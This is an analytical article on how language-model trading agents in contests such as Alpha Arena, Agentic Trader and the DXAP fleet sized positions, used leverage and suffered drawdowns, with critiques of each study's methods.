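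The portfolio was also concentrated. The squared shares of its three positions sum to 0.60, equivalent to about 1.7 equal positions. That figure overstates the diversification because all three positions were bets on rising cryptocurrency prices. In the prompt's technical data, bitcoin's average four-hour range was about $1,070, or 1%. A move of that size in the bitcoin position alone would have changed the account's value by about 5%.

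Nof1's software recorded the dollars at risk in each of Claude's trades: $997 for bitcoin, $595 for XRP and $358 for ether. The total of $1,949 is 16% of the account, but it only counts losses from the price at which Claude entered each trade. By 20 October the positions had gained $2,576, which would also have been lost if prices had fallen to the stops. Hitting all three stops would have cost about $4,570, or 37% of the account's value at that time. This holds only if all three stops worked. The account data list order numbers for the bitcoin and ether stops but "−1" for the XRP stop, so there may have been no standing order for it on the exchange.

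Assuming the portfolio's underlying coins had a combined daily volatility of 2%, 7.4x would be the best leverage under Peters's formula only if the coins rose by an average of about 0.3% a day, which would nearly triple their price in a year. Claude didn't hold this leverage permanently, and a trader with a very reliable short-term signal might expect such a return for a few hours, but nothing in the season's results suggests that the models had such a signal.

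The bitcoin position closed at its target shortly afterwards, with a gain of about $1,844 before fees. The price had risen only 2.8% since Claude bought, but the gain was 18% of the account's value at the time of the order. Closing the position reduced effective leverage to about 1.8x. Nof1 chose a winning trade as its example, but Claude ended the season with $6,919, 44% less than the account was worth that morning.

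### Season 1.5: US stocks and four sets of instructions

The next season officially ran from 20 November to 3 December 2025. It had eight contestants: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek v3.1, Qwen3-Max and Grok 4 from the first season, plus GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2 Thinking. They used the trade.xyz platform to trade synthetic contracts that tracked Tesla, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Palantir and the Nasdaq-100 index. According to Sina, the contracts' liquidity and settlement rules differ from those of ordinary shares.

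Each model traded four separate accounts of $10,000, one in each mode, so Nof1 put up $320,000 in total:

- New Baseline had an updated prompt and more data, including news and company fundamentals.
- Monk Mode emphasized preserving capital and encouraged the models to do less.
- Situational Awareness showed each model its rivals' results and ranking.
- Max Leverage was the high-leverage mode. Sina describes it as lifting the leverage limit, while a student paper on the season describes a fixed 20x on the Nasdaq contract and 10x on the others.

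The discrepancy over the last mode affects what its results can show. They would show how much leverage the models chose without a limit only if Nof1 lifted it. If Nof1 instead fixed the leverage, the results would show only how well the models traded at that level.

Six of the 32 accounts made a profit, and together the accounts lost about a third of their money, Business Standard reported. In the first season, two of six accounts made a profit and the combined loss was 28%. The new harness provided news and fundamentals, which the models lacked in October, but the results were no better. The markets were also different, so the comparison can't show whether the extra information helped.

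Grok 4.20 was the most successful model. According to Sina, it gained 34.59% in its Situational Awareness account and 12.11% across all four of its accounts. The other three must therefore have gained less than 5% on average, so most of the model's profit came from one account.

Situational Awareness also gave the models a different goal, which the student paper describes as finishing first. A contestant in last place can't fall any further in the ranking, so a bet with a 10% chance of doubling the account and a 90% chance of emptying it can be attractive, even though it is a terrible way to manage money. The published totals don't show whether any model behaved like this. Grok 4.20 made only 158 trades in this mode, but Sina cautions that this may have had nothing to do with seeing its rivals' results.

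Qwen3-Max traded 1,418 times under the same prompt, after making 43 trades in all of season 1, so trading rarely was not a fixed trait of the model. The counts may not be directly comparable, however, because trading records sometimes list one order as many trades. Grok's records from this season, for example, include nine purchases of the Nasdaq contract within three seconds, all at the same price and some worth less than $50, which were probably parts of a single order.

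### Did the defensive instructions reduce risk?

The only detailed source on how the modes differed is a tenth-grade school project by Lu. *Emergent Behaviors of Artificial Intelligences in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments* compares New Baseline with Monk Mode for seven of the eight models. Lu and Wang present the project on a youth science fair's website under the title *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*. The project uses public account records from 12 November to 12 December, which include a test phase before the official season and nine days after it.

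| Model | Result, Baseline | Result, Monk | Average leverage, Baseline | Average leverage, Monk | Fees, Baseline | Fees, Monk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | +$48 | +$366 | 9.1x | 5.7x | $966 | $298 |
| GPT-5.1 | −$1,959 | −$1,252 | 8.1x | 8.6x | $907 | $529 |
| Qwen3-Max | −$4,137 | −$679 | 8.6x | 7.1x | $1,299 | $582 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | −$5,053 | +$730 | 9.4x | 9.4x | $1,305 | $1,923 |
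| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −$5,425 | −$1,915 | 8.9x | 8.8x | $2,086 | $364 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | −$5,765 | −$1,045 | 9.2x | 8.5x | $2,114 | $1,830 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −$6,494 | −$1,094 | 8.4x | 8.8x | $1,876 | $1,067 |

All seven models did better with the defensive instructions. The average loss was 41% of the starting balance in New Baseline and 7% in Monk Mode. A general fall in share prices can't easily explain the heavy losses in New Baseline. The S&P 500 fell 3.3% in the first week, but by 10 December it was only 0.3% below its starting level.

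Average leverage hardly changed, going from 8.8x to 8.1x. It fell in four accounts, rose in two and stayed the same in one. Total fees fell by 38%, or about $4,000, which accounts for only a sixth of the $23,900 improvement in results.

One possible explanation is that the models took smaller positions. Lu does not define "average leverage". If it is the average of the leverage the models chose for individual positions, an account could cut its exposure by 90% without changing the figure. The trades Lu reproduces fit this explanation. In New Baseline, DeepSeek closed a Nasdaq position worth $28,040, almost five times its account of less than $6,000. In Monk Mode a day earlier, it sold $3,360 of Microsoft, or 0.3 times its account of nearly $11,800. Its average leverage was 9.4x in both modes. Similarly, Grok had a $41,360 Microsoft position in New Baseline, about four times its account, and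 made Tesla trades of about half its account in Monk Mode. Lu picked only a few trades, and some of the sales may have closed only part of a position, so these examples can't establish how large the models' positions usually were.

Weekly balances also suggest that Monk Mode was less risky. DeepSeek's New Baseline account fell from $10,291 to $4,947, a drawdown of 52%, while its Monk Mode account had a drawdown of about 10%. Grok's drawdowns were about 10% in New Baseline and 3% in Monk Mode. Because these figures use weekly balances, they miss any deeper falls within a week. Lu's tables also contain errors. For instance, some profit figures in DeepSeek's New Baseline table appear to come from its Monk Mode account, but the balances used here are consistent with the percentage changes next to them.

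The comparison benefits from having the same models trade the same contracts in the same weeks. But it covers only one month, and the seven accounts in each mode shared the same market moves, so they aren't seven independent tests. Monk Mode also changed several instructions at once, so the results can't show which ones mattered. Besides the advice to trade less, Lu mentions trading thresholds and guidance on risk management, and Sina describes strict stop-losses.

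Lu left out the Max Leverage mode on the grounds that high fees distorted account values. Those fees are a reason to include the mode in a study of risk, because they grow with notional value and are therefore one of the costs of leverage.

Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, told Business Standard that in this season Claude mostly bet on rising prices, Gemini readily bet on falling ones, and Qwen would take risks with high leverage. The first two observations match season 1. The third does not appear in Lu's figures, where Qwen's average leverage was slightly below the mean in New Baseline and the second lowest in Monk Mode. Qwen may have taken larger positions at similar leverage, or Azhang may have been describing the other two modes.

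### Season 2 had not begun by late November 2026

In May 2026, Business Standard reported that Nof1 was preparing a second full season in which the models would have web search, more data, more time to think and the ability to take several steps before a decision. On 27 November 2026, Sina wrote that the season had still not started. Citing information from Nof1's investors, it said season 2 would now concentrate on a model that Nof1 is developing itself, with a longer contest and more control experiments.

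Alpha Arena therefore has no results for the models released in 2026. If the contestants change, comparing results with season 1 will also be harder, because a model trained for trading might take different risks from a general-purpose one.

### Hong Kong University's Agentic Trader

In April 2026, the Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Lab at the University of Hong Kong's business school started Agentic Trader, a test of newer models. Ten models each received $100,000 and the same tools, data and leverage settings. They traded precious metals, the S&P index and major currency pairs such as the euro against the dollar. The lab did not prescribe a strategy. The school's *Testing AI in the Real World* announced the results of the first six weeks.

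This contest may not have used real money. The announcement refers to live markets and live price data but never says that the $100,000 accounts held real money. A practice account at a currency broker would also fit that description. Until the lab clarifies this, the results are best treated as practice-account results.

Qwen3.5 Plus gained 9.9% and finished in the top three with Kimi K2.5 and ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite. GPT-5.4 finished close to its starting balance, Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the larger losses, and DeepSeek V3.2 lost 15.1%. In its announcement, the lab ranked Qwen first in the main findings but further down described Kimi's return as the strongest over the same six weeks. That description appears in a discussion of risk, so the lab may have meant the best return relative to risk.

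The announcement describes leverage and drawdown without giving figures. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and DeepSeek used relatively high leverage and had larger drawdowns. Kimi managed its risk more carefully, and GPT-5.4 kept its exposure low, which limited both its gains and its fluctuations. DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini each made more than 1,000 trades, or over 30 per weekday. Grok-4.1 Fast made about 200, and the three best performers each made between 500 and 800.

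The lab concludes that more risk and more trading did not necessarily bring higher returns. That fairly describes these six weeks, but it is little help in judging whether the risks were reasonable. A highly leveraged account can finish first or last depending on which way the market moves, and results from ten accounts over one period are not enough to distinguish poor position sizing from bad luck.

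### What carried over from one contest to the next

The rankings did not hold from one contest to the next. DeepSeek came second in season 1 and last in Agentic Trader. Qwen finished first in both, but in between it lost 41% in New Baseline. The contests often used different versions of the models, in different markets, so even a real difference in skill might not have lasted.

Some models' trading habits were more stable than their rankings. Claude preferred long positions in both Alpha Arena seasons. GPT-5 took much smaller positions than Qwen in Nof1's trial runs, and GPT-5.4 kept its exposure low in Hong Kong. Gemini was less consistent, as Nof1 found that Gemini 2.5 Pro also took much smaller positions than Qwen, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the models with the highest leverage in Agentic Trader. GPT-5 had the largest loss in season 1 despite its relatively small positions. A position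 much smaller than Qwen's could still be too large for the account in a contest where even the winner lost at least 39% from its peak.

The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 arenas. All of them had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two. Having a profitable model in every arena is weak evidence of skill, because if six models each had an independent one-in-three chance of a profit, at least one would make money 91% of the time. The median result is more informative. If the median model were as likely to make money as to lose it, it would make money in two or fewer of 11 independent arenas about 3% of the time. The true probability is higher because arenas that ran in the same months shared some of the same market moves.

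Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, told Business Standard that most of these experiments are too short and noisy for firm conclusions. He also expects the same agents to do better inside a good hedge fund, with proprietary research and better execution. These might improve an agent's trades and reduce its costs, but a fall of a few per cent could still cause a large loss on a position several times the size of the account.

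## Leverage and position size: what sets them

Nof1 gave six models the same prompt, and they took positions of very different sizes. The research group DXRG has records of hundreds of agents that ran mostly on one model, while their users chose the settings. DXRG concludes that the settings and software around a model determine how much risk an agent takes.

### The DXAP fleet

DXAP is the platform behind DXRG's perpetual-futures fleet. Barton and colleagues cover its test phase from 8 June to 15 August 2026. Users created between 500 and 599 agents, depending on the counting method, and 91 to 117 of them were active at a time. The agents could trade about 100 perpetual futures on Hyperliquid. On 22 July, 86 of the 91 active agents ran on the same model, Qwen3.7-plus.

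Users set up an agent with five sliders, each from 1 to 5, for risk tolerance, trading frequency, trade size, holding style and diversification. They could also write a strategy in ordinary language. The harness turned the slider settings and any written strategy into a prompt. Each position had isolated margin, so the leverage chosen for it set its liquidation price.

Most accounts were paper accounts that started with $10,000 and followed live prices, without slippage or funding payments. Agents traded real money for six of the 19 users, in 5,035 executed orders of $14 to $2,000 each. The typical paper position was larger, at about $3,500 to $5,400. People may well choose bolder settings when the money isn't real, but Barton and colleagues analyze the paper and real accounts together. If the 19 users are everyone on the platform, they created about 30 agents each on average, and the agents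 reflect the preferences of very few people.

DXRG built the platform, analyzed its own data and publishes only aggregate figures, so outsiders cannot rerun the analysis. The paper has not been peer reviewed. DXRG's business is developing harnesses, so it has an interest in the conclusion that harnesses matter most. The paper does report poor results openly. Between 8 June and 26 July, the fleet's closed trades lost $217,000 after fees, mostly in paper trading.

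### What moved an agent's leverage

Each step up the risk slider was associated with an extra 0.425x of leverage, or about 1.7x from the lowest setting to the highest. That range is modest compared with the median position's leverage of 5.0x, so the slider alone does not explain why some agents took far more leverage than others.

The identity of the agent explains more. Differences between agents' average leverage account for 60% of the variation in leverage across the fleet, and the other 40% is variation between positions of the same agent. The 60% reflects everything that stayed the same for an agent, including its sliders, strategy text and schedule.

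Barton and colleagues overstate how fixed chosen leverage is when they call it "essentially a configuration constant". If each agent had never changed its leverage, agent identity would explain 100% of the variation.

When users named a leverage in their strategy text, the agents followed it closely, with a rank correlation of 0.84 between the named leverage and the leverage used. Rank correlation compares only the order, so agents told to use 10x generally used more than agents told to use 5x, but not necessarily exactly 10x. Position size was much more weakly related to market conditions, recent profits and the version of the prompt.

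Users chose these settings themselves. Someone who wants large bets may both raise the risk slider and write an aggressive strategy, in which case the 0.425x would include some of the effect of the strategy text.

In DXRG's earlier fleet, DX Terminal Pro, a slider had a much stronger effect on trade size. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes 3,505 agents that traded 12 tokens with real money for 21 days, without leverage. All used the same Qwen model and prompt template, which DXRG left unchanged throughout. Agents spent about 2% of their available funds on a purchase at the lowest setting of the trade-size slider and about 95% at the highest. Users again chose their own settings, but a range this wide is hard to attribute to anything except the slider.

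Prompt wording can also change position size when nobody intended it as a risk setting. In tests before the launch of DX Terminal Pro, some agents treated the phrase "allocate up to 33%" as a target instead of a ceiling, divided their money equally and kept trading to restore the equal weights. In another test, agents misunderstood a rule that compensated holders of a token when it was eliminated from the contest, and they sold when they saw the price crash. After DXRG rewrote the explanation to begin with the compensation, the share of money invested rose from 42.9% to 78.0% in the affected group.

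Strategy text can also override a slider. In DX Terminal Pro, agents on the lowest activity setting traded in 3.95% of turns instead of 1.51% when their users insisted on trading in the strategy text. That was still far below the 16.8% for agents on the highest setting. In DXAP, which has the same five sliders, strategy text routinely overrode the frequency slider. A user who sets a slider to "cautious" and then writes an enthusiastic strategy can't know which one the agent will follow without knowing which one the harness prioritizes.

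### Same leverage in calm and volatile markets

Barton and colleagues examined 6,400 DXAP positions that closed by 24 July. For each one, they calculated the asset's volatility as the standard deviation of its hourly returns over the 24 hours before the agent bought or sold. They sorted the positions into six groups of about 1,067, from least to most volatile. A basis point (bp) is one hundredth of one per cent.

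| Group | Hourly volatility | Median chosen leverage | Median notional | Liquidation rate | Median return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (calmest) | 30.8 bp | 5.0x | $3,500 | 0.7% | −10.6 bp |
| 2 | 49.2 bp | 5.0x | $4,000 | 2.2% | −34.3 bp |
| 3 | 70.3 bp | 5.0x | $5,000 | 4.6% | −44.5 bp |
| 4 | 93.9 bp | 5.0x | $5,140 | 3.9% | −49.0 bp |
| 5 | 121.8 bp | 5.0x | $5,405 | 3.6% | −54.9 bp |
| 6 (most volatile) | 175.2 bp | 5.0x | $5,000 | 4.3% | −98.2 bp |

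Volatility rose 5.7-fold from the first group to the last, while median leverage stayed at 5.0x. Across all positions, the rank correlation between volatility and leverage was −0.001. Agents tended to take somewhat larger positions in assets that moved more, with a correlation of 0.165 between volatility and notional.

Leverage of 5x is much more dangerous in a volatile market. With the simulation's maintenance margin of 0.4%, a 5x long position is liquidated after the price falls 19.7%. If hourly returns are independent, daily volatility is hourly volatility times the square root of 24, which gives 1.5% in the calmest group and 8.6% in the most volatile. The fall that triggers liquidation is therefore about 13 times daily volatility in the calmest group and 2.3 times in the most volatile.

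The real exchange's higher maintenance margins would trigger liquidation after a smaller price move. With a maintenance margin of 10%, for example, a 5x long is liquidated after a fall of 11.1%. Exchanges usually require more collateral for volatile assets, so the simulation probably understates liquidations most in the groups where they were already common.

However, volatility alone can't explain who was liquidated. The liquidation rate reached 4.6% in the third group and then stayed at around 4%. A few liquidations also occurred in the calmest group, where only an extraordinary price move would have liquidated a 5x position. The liquidated positions probably had much higher leverage, which a median does not show.

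Returns also worsened with volatility, falling from −8.5 bp in the calmest group to −53.6 bp in the most volatile, even with the 205 liquidations excluded. Barton and colleagues attribute the decline to sizing, because entry quality didn't differ when every trade was tested with the same automatic exit. But the returns appear to be per dollar of notional, so changing a position's size wouldn't by itself change them.

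A simpler explanation is that volatile assets magnify both gains and losses. Dividing each group's median return by its hourly volatility gives −0.34 for the calmest group and between −0.45 and −0.70 for the others, with no clear trend. Relative to volatility, the agents' typical trade was about equally poor in groups 2 to 6, and it lost more where prices moved more.

### What sizing by volatility would have changed

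The usual remedy is to make notional inversely proportional to volatility, so that an ordinary price move changes the value of every position by the same dollar amount. At the median sizes in the table, an ordinary hourly move was worth about $11 in the calmest group ($3,500 × 0.308%) and $88 in the most volatile ($5,000 × 1.752%), an eightfold difference.

With average notional across the six groups unchanged, the agents would have needed positions of about $9,900 in the calmest assets and $1,750 in the most volatile for an ordinary hourly move to be worth the same in both, about $31. If returns per dollar had stayed the same, the typical loss per position, averaged over the groups, would have dropped from about $24 to $16. By this rough calculation from medians, better sizing could have cut the losses by around a third but would not have made the trades profitable.

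Applying the same rule to chosen leverage would keep the liquidation price roughly the same number of ordinary moves away. An agent that used 5x in the calmest group would use 0.9x in the most volatile, which means no borrowing. Using the rule to raise leverage would be reckless, because an agent that used 5x in the most volatile group would use 28x in the calmest, based on a single quiet day. A sensible version sets a maximum for calm markets and only reduces leverage from there.

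Under Peters's formula, the best leverage equals the average return divided by the squared volatility, so the reduction can be much larger. If the expected return were the same in every group, a 5.7-fold increase in volatility would reduce the best leverage by a factor of about 32. The best leverage is also zero when the expected return is zero, and Barton and colleagues found no group of agents with a reliable profit.

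### Do the models fail to notice risk?

A controlled experiment suggests that models do respond to risk when they have to assess it. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) gave three simulated tasks to six models, including Qwen3-Max and GPT-5.2, and to 100 people. The tasks were steering a drone through wind, deciding how urgently a patient needed treatment, and dividing money among assets with low, medium and high volatility. Each participant rated the risk of the situation from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared this rating with how cautiously the participant acted.

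In all three tasks, all six models became more cautious as the risk they perceived rose. The DXAP agents did not face a comparable choice, because their task was not built around a risk rating and many had a risk setting or a leverage figure from their user. The experiment also did not include Qwen3.7-plus, the main model in the fleet. Still, the results make it unlikely that the flat 5.0x comes from a general inability to connect risk with position size.

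The agents more likely treated leverage as something the user had already decided. Asking an agent to calculate its distance to liquidation before trading did not change its position sizes either, although the calculation makes the risk explicit.

### Where the liquidations clustered

Of the 6,400 positions, 205 ended in liquidation, and these accounted for 74% of gross losses. Agents set to a momentum strategy, which follows recent price trends, and the highest trading frequency opened about 11% of the positions but had 128 of the liquidations, or 62%. Roughly 18% of their positions ended in liquidation, compared with 1.4% of all others.

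Barton and colleagues also compared positions day by day, so a single bad day in the market could not explain the difference. The odds of liquidation were 22 times as high for this combination (confidence interval 13 to 37). The researchers may have found the combination by searching through many, which exaggerates an effect, but hardly by that much. Seventy different agents had these settings, so one malfunctioning agent was not responsible.

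Momentum agents with lower frequency settings opened 411 positions and had no liquidations, where the 1.4% rate would predict five or six, so a momentum strategy was not enough on its own to produce liquidations. The role of the frequency slider is harder to explain because it doesn't change the liquidation price. Users who wanted the most frequent trading may also have asked for high leverage, or the fastest agents may have opened several positions during the same price swing. The published figures do not distinguish between these explanations.

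The evidence supports the claim that an agent's setup predicts whether it will be liquidated. Barton and colleagues go further and infer that risk in the fleet was a choice made at setup and not a series of bad decisions by the model. But even with the riskiest combination of settings, about four in five positions avoided liquidation, and the model still chose the asset, direction and timing of each trade. The prediction is still useful to a platform operator, because checking one ninth of the positions would cover nearly two thirds of the liquidations.

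### The comparison with retail traders

DXRG compared its agents with 1,961 traders from Hyperliquid's leaderboard whose accounts held between $1,000 and $100,000. The figures come from short periods ending on 15 August.

| Measure | DXAP agents | Retail traders |
|---|---|---|
| Median effective leverage | 0.096x | 0.022x |
| Median chosen leverage | 5.0x | not reported |
| Trades opened as long positions | about 78% | about 60% |
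| Median holding time | 2.05 hours | 2.18 hours |
| Profitable round trips | 41% | 50% |
| Accounts in profit over the week | 15% | 53% |

The agents had about 4.4 times the effective leverage of the retail traders. The agents' 5.0x figure is the leverage they chose on individual positions, and comparing it with the retail traders' effective leverage of 0.022x would wrongly suggest a gap of more than 200 times. DXRG doesn't report the leverage that retail traders chose, which may also have been 5x or more on small positions.

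Both medians for effective leverage are very low. If every asset moved 10% against them, the typical agent would lose about 1% of its account and the typical retail trader about 0.2%. The danger is in the most heavily exposed accounts, which the medians don't reflect.

The agents' figure is also hard to reconcile with the volatility table. A typical $5,000 position in a $10,000 account would be 0.5x, five times the reported median. The table ends in July and the comparison is from August, so positions may have shrunk. DXRG may also have measured many accounts when they held very little.

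The difference in results is less certain than the nine-point gap in win rates suggests. The agents' win rate comes from 353 round trips over four days. If these are treated as independent, the standard error is 2.6 percentage points, but DXRG estimates that intervals calculated this way are about 2.5 times too narrow, which raises the error to roughly 6.5 points. The two groups also traded under different conditions. The retail traders had real money at stake, and because they were sampled from a leaderboard, successful traders may be overrepresented. The agents had an advantage because the simulation didn't charge them slippage or funding.

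### Model or harness?

Nof1 and DXRG could each detect only the effect of what they varied, so their findings may not conflict. In Nof1's Alpha Arena, Qwen3-Max took positions several times the size of GPT-5's. The models shared a prompt and a data feed and began with equal accounts, so the differences had to come from the models, the way their accounts developed, or chance. DXRG claims that settings are decisive, but about 95% of active agents in DXAP ran on one model on the day DXRG counted. Differences between models could therefore explain very little of the variation in leverage there, however large those differences are.

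Suppose one model uses 4x leverage by default and another uses 12x, and a slider can raise or lower either figure by up to 3x. In a contest with the slider in the middle, the second model would take three times as much leverage as the first. In a fleet that ran only the first model, leverage would range from 1x to 7x, and the slider would account for all of the variation.

The two harnesses also left different decisions to the model. In Alpha Arena, models chose their own position sizes based on available cash, leverage and their own risk preference, and no user asked for a particular figure. In DXAP, a slider or a number in the strategy often fixed the size before the model could choose. A model's default position size is visible when nothing else fixes it. Even in Alpha Arena, the prompt influenced how that default appeared, because it linked size to confidence.

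There is other evidence that models have defaults. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, five of the six models kept the same order from most cautious to boldest in all three tasks. Grok 4, the exception, was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. Leaving out Grok 4 makes the result look better, but if the rankings were random, the chance that any five of the six models would keep the same order in all three tasks would still be less than 1 in 2,000.

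Instructions can shift these defaults. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) found that Llama gave relatively conservative answers to an investor questionnaire, Gemini moderate ones and GPT moderately aggressive ones, but all three changed their answers when told to assume a different risk tolerance. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) found that prompts shifted the risk preferences of every type of model it tested, though the resulting preferences were less clearly separated in reasoning models than in models with only basic training. But questionnaires are a poor guide to position sizes. GPT gave the most aggressive questionnaire answers of the three models, while GPT-5 took relatively small positions in Nof1's trial runs.

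Trading results provide some independent evidence that the harness matters. *When Agents Trade* tested four agent designs with five models on two stocks and two cryptocurrencies for two months. It reports that changing the design affected outcomes more than changing the model. The model still mattered in some cases. One design trading Tesla returned 40.8% with GPT-4.1 and 10.6% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The agents could only buy, sell or hold, so the test doesn't measure how large a position they would choose.

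The size of the harness effect may depend on the model. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested whether models followed banking conduct rules in five harnesses. One Qwen model complied in 82.1% of cases when it had to search for the policy and in 93.6% when a reviewer checked its work, while one DeepSeek model showed no significant difference between harnesses. The evidence for a difference between models is only suggestive (p = 0.07), and following conduct rules is a different task from choosing leverage.

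The way DXRG chose its models may have made user settings look more powerful. Before launching DX Terminal Pro, it compared candidates on 250 trading situations, and Barton and colleagues suspect that literal instruction-following was an advantage in that comparison. The same settings might have had less effect with a less obedient model.

Separating the model's influence on leverage and position size from the setting's requires testing several models in several settings. Season 1.5 of Alpha Arena came closest to such a test, but average leverage differed little between models or prompts, and the records of position sizes are too incomplete to separate the two influences.

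DXRG could run a better test with the situations it has already saved. It would give each situation to several models at every slider setting, and once with no risk setting, then compare the notional value and leverage of their orders. The published results of its earlier replay do not include order sizes.

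## Portfolios without borrowing: concentration, cash and drawdown

An agent that cannot borrow cannot be liquidated and can lose at most the money in its account. Within that limit, its risk depends on how much it invests, how few assets it buys and how closely those assets move together.

For a portfolio of n equal holdings, one formula combines all three. If each holding has volatility σ and every pair has the same correlation ρ (0 for unrelated assets, 1 for assets that move in step), the portfolio's volatility is

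s × σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n),

where s is the share of the account that is invested. Buying more assets shrinks only the term with n in it. The part that comes from correlation remains, and only a larger cash share or less similar assets can reduce it.

### Two portfolios with the same concentration score

Suppose one agent puts 20% of its account into each of five technology companies. Another puts 20% each into a technology company, a bank, an electricity utility, a drug maker and a food company. Both portfolios score 0.20 on the concentration index, and neither holds cash.

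If every stock has a daily volatility of 2%, and the correlation is 0.7 between the technology stocks and 0.2 between the stocks in the mixed portfolio, then the technology portfolio has a daily volatility of 1.74% and the mixed one 1.20%. The technology portfolio is as diversified as 1.3 uncorrelated stocks, and the mixed one as 2.8.

Adding more technology stocks would barely reduce volatility, which would still be 1.68% with a hundred of them. Moving 31% of the account into cash would lower volatility to the mixed portfolio's level. The difference between the two portfolios is larger in a shock to one industry. If technology stocks fall 15% and everything else falls 3%, the agent holding only technology stocks loses 15% and the agent with the mixed portfolio loses 5.4%.

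### Drawdowns in three stock tests

*LiveTradeBench* tested 21 models for 50 trading days, from 18 August to 24 October 2025. Each model divided a simulated account between cash and 15 large US stocks from several industries. In a second account, it bet on ten yes-or-no questions on Polymarket, a prediction market.

*AI-Trader* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested six models in three markets: Nasdaq-100 stocks, 50 large Chinese stocks and ten cryptocurrencies. The stock tests ran from 1 October to 7 November 2025 and the cryptocurrency test from 1 to 14 November. The agents received data on prices and their own holdings, and had to look up everything else. Their instructions were to maximize returns, with no mention of risk. The paper doesn't state that the accounts held real money, so they are best treated as simulated.

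*StockBench* is a backtest on 20 stocks from the Dow Jones index, covering March to June 2025.

| Assets | Period | Agents' maximum drawdowns | Drawdown of the passive benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 US stocks | Aug–Oct 2025 | 1.8% to 3.5% | none given |
| 10 Polymarket questions | Aug–Oct 2025 | 7.5% to 72.1% | none given |
| Nasdaq-100 stocks | Oct–Nov 2025 | 4.9% to 10.6% | 3.9% |
| 50 Chinese stocks | Oct–Nov 2025 | 2.2% to 5.9% | 2.0% |
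| 10 cryptocurrencies | Nov 2025 | 14.0% to 20.2% | 15.7% |
| 20 Dow Jones stocks | Mar–Jun 2025 | 11.2% to 14.9% | 15.2% |

The choice of assets mattered far more than the choice of model. All 21 models in *LiveTradeBench* made money on stocks, and 17 of them lost money on Polymarket, where the median drawdown was 35%. A Polymarket contract pays a dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If its price drops from 22 cents to 15, the holder loses 32% without borrowing.

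GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash took part in both live stock tests. Their drawdowns were 2.5 to 4.2 times as large with the Nasdaq-100 stocks as with the 15 stocks in *LiveTradeBench*, although both tests included the market fall of 10 October. The dates, prompts and trading intervals also differed, but the *LiveTradeBench* list included Coca-Cola, Walmart and Johnson & Johnson, while the Nasdaq-100 list consisted largely of technology companies. Whoever chooses the permitted assets therefore makes part of the risk decision before the agent starts.

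The agents trading Nasdaq-100 stocks also added risk themselves. All six accounts were more volatile than a fund tracking the index, with annual volatility between 22% and 33% against the fund's 17%. Without borrowing, mixing the fund with cash cannot make an account more volatile than the fund, so the excess must come from holding fewer stocks or more volatile ones. GPT-5 returned 1.6% with a drawdown of 10.6%, while the fund returned 1.9% with a drawdown of 3.9%. MiniMax-M2 had the best result, a return of 9.6% with a drawdown of 4.9%, but five weeks is too short a period to tell whether that was skill.

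In the Chinese market, volatility was a poor guide to the agents' losses. An account that declines a little every day has low volatility but still loses money. Five of the six agents were less volatile than the index, but all six had deeper drawdowns. GPT-5 was less than half as volatile as the index, and it lost 3.5% while the index gained 1.7%.

### Portfolio styles and their effect on risk

*LiveTradeBench* found that models had recognizable portfolio styles. GPT-4o concentrated on Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, while GPT-5 bought a broader range of stocks in smaller amounts and almost always kept less than 10% in cash. Llama 4 Scout held more than 20% in cash throughout.

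These differences barely affected the results. GPT-4o's annual volatility was 10.4% and GPT-5's was 10.6%, with drawdowns of 2.4% and 2.5%. Llama 4 Scout had a slightly larger drawdown of 2.6%, despite its cash. GPT-4o may have offset its concentration with cash, and Llama 4 Scout may have bought riskier stocks with the rest of its money. Judging an agent's risk requires knowing how many holdings it has, what they are, and how much cash it keeps.

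In *LiveTradeBench*'s stock test, GPT-5's volatility and drawdown were both close to the median of the 21 models, although the paper describes it as risk-seeking. That description fits GPT-5's Polymarket account better, because its drawdown there was 39%.

Counting positions can mislead in the same way. Fan and colleagues observed that Gemini 2.5 Flash held single positions in the US market but as many as 30 in the Chinese one before selling them. But its US account was the second least volatile of the six, which suggests it was not fully invested in one technology stock.

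### How agents used cash

Holding cash is the simplest way for an unleveraged agent to reduce risk. If an agent moves from 100% invested to 60%, every loss shrinks by 40%, whatever investments it holds.

In *LiveTradeBench*, the average cash share fell from 17% to 7.5% within four trading days at the end of August, during a rally in technology stocks. On 10 October, when Tesla fell more than 5% and Nvidia and Amazon more than 4%, every agent lost money, and most then raised their cash. The average agent held less cash after prices rose and more after they fell. The effect on risk was small, since with 7.5% in cash instead of 17%, a 3% fall in the agent's stocks costs 2.8% of the account instead of 2.5%.

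Gemini 2.5 Pro already had a fairly high cash share and increased it before the fall, so it lost the least of all 21 models that day. But over the full 50 days, its drawdown of 2.9% was above the median, and its return of 2.0% was among the lowest.

DeepSeek's trades on the same day are the main example of good risk management in Fan and colleagues. The agent had about 99% of its account in technology stocks. After finding news of threatened US tariffs on Chinese goods, it cut that to 70%, bought stocks such as PepsiCo and American Electric Power, and kept 17.3% in cash. If technology stocks fell 4% and the other holdings stayed level, this change would reduce the account's loss from 4.0% to 2.8%.

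The example is less impressive in the context of the whole test. With 99% of its portfolio in one industry, the agent had a lot of risk to remove, and 70% is still concentrated. DeepSeek's maximum drawdown over the five weeks was 8.6%, more than twice the index fund's. Two weeks later, in its Chinese account, a similar defensive move into energy and banking stocks made it miss a rally.

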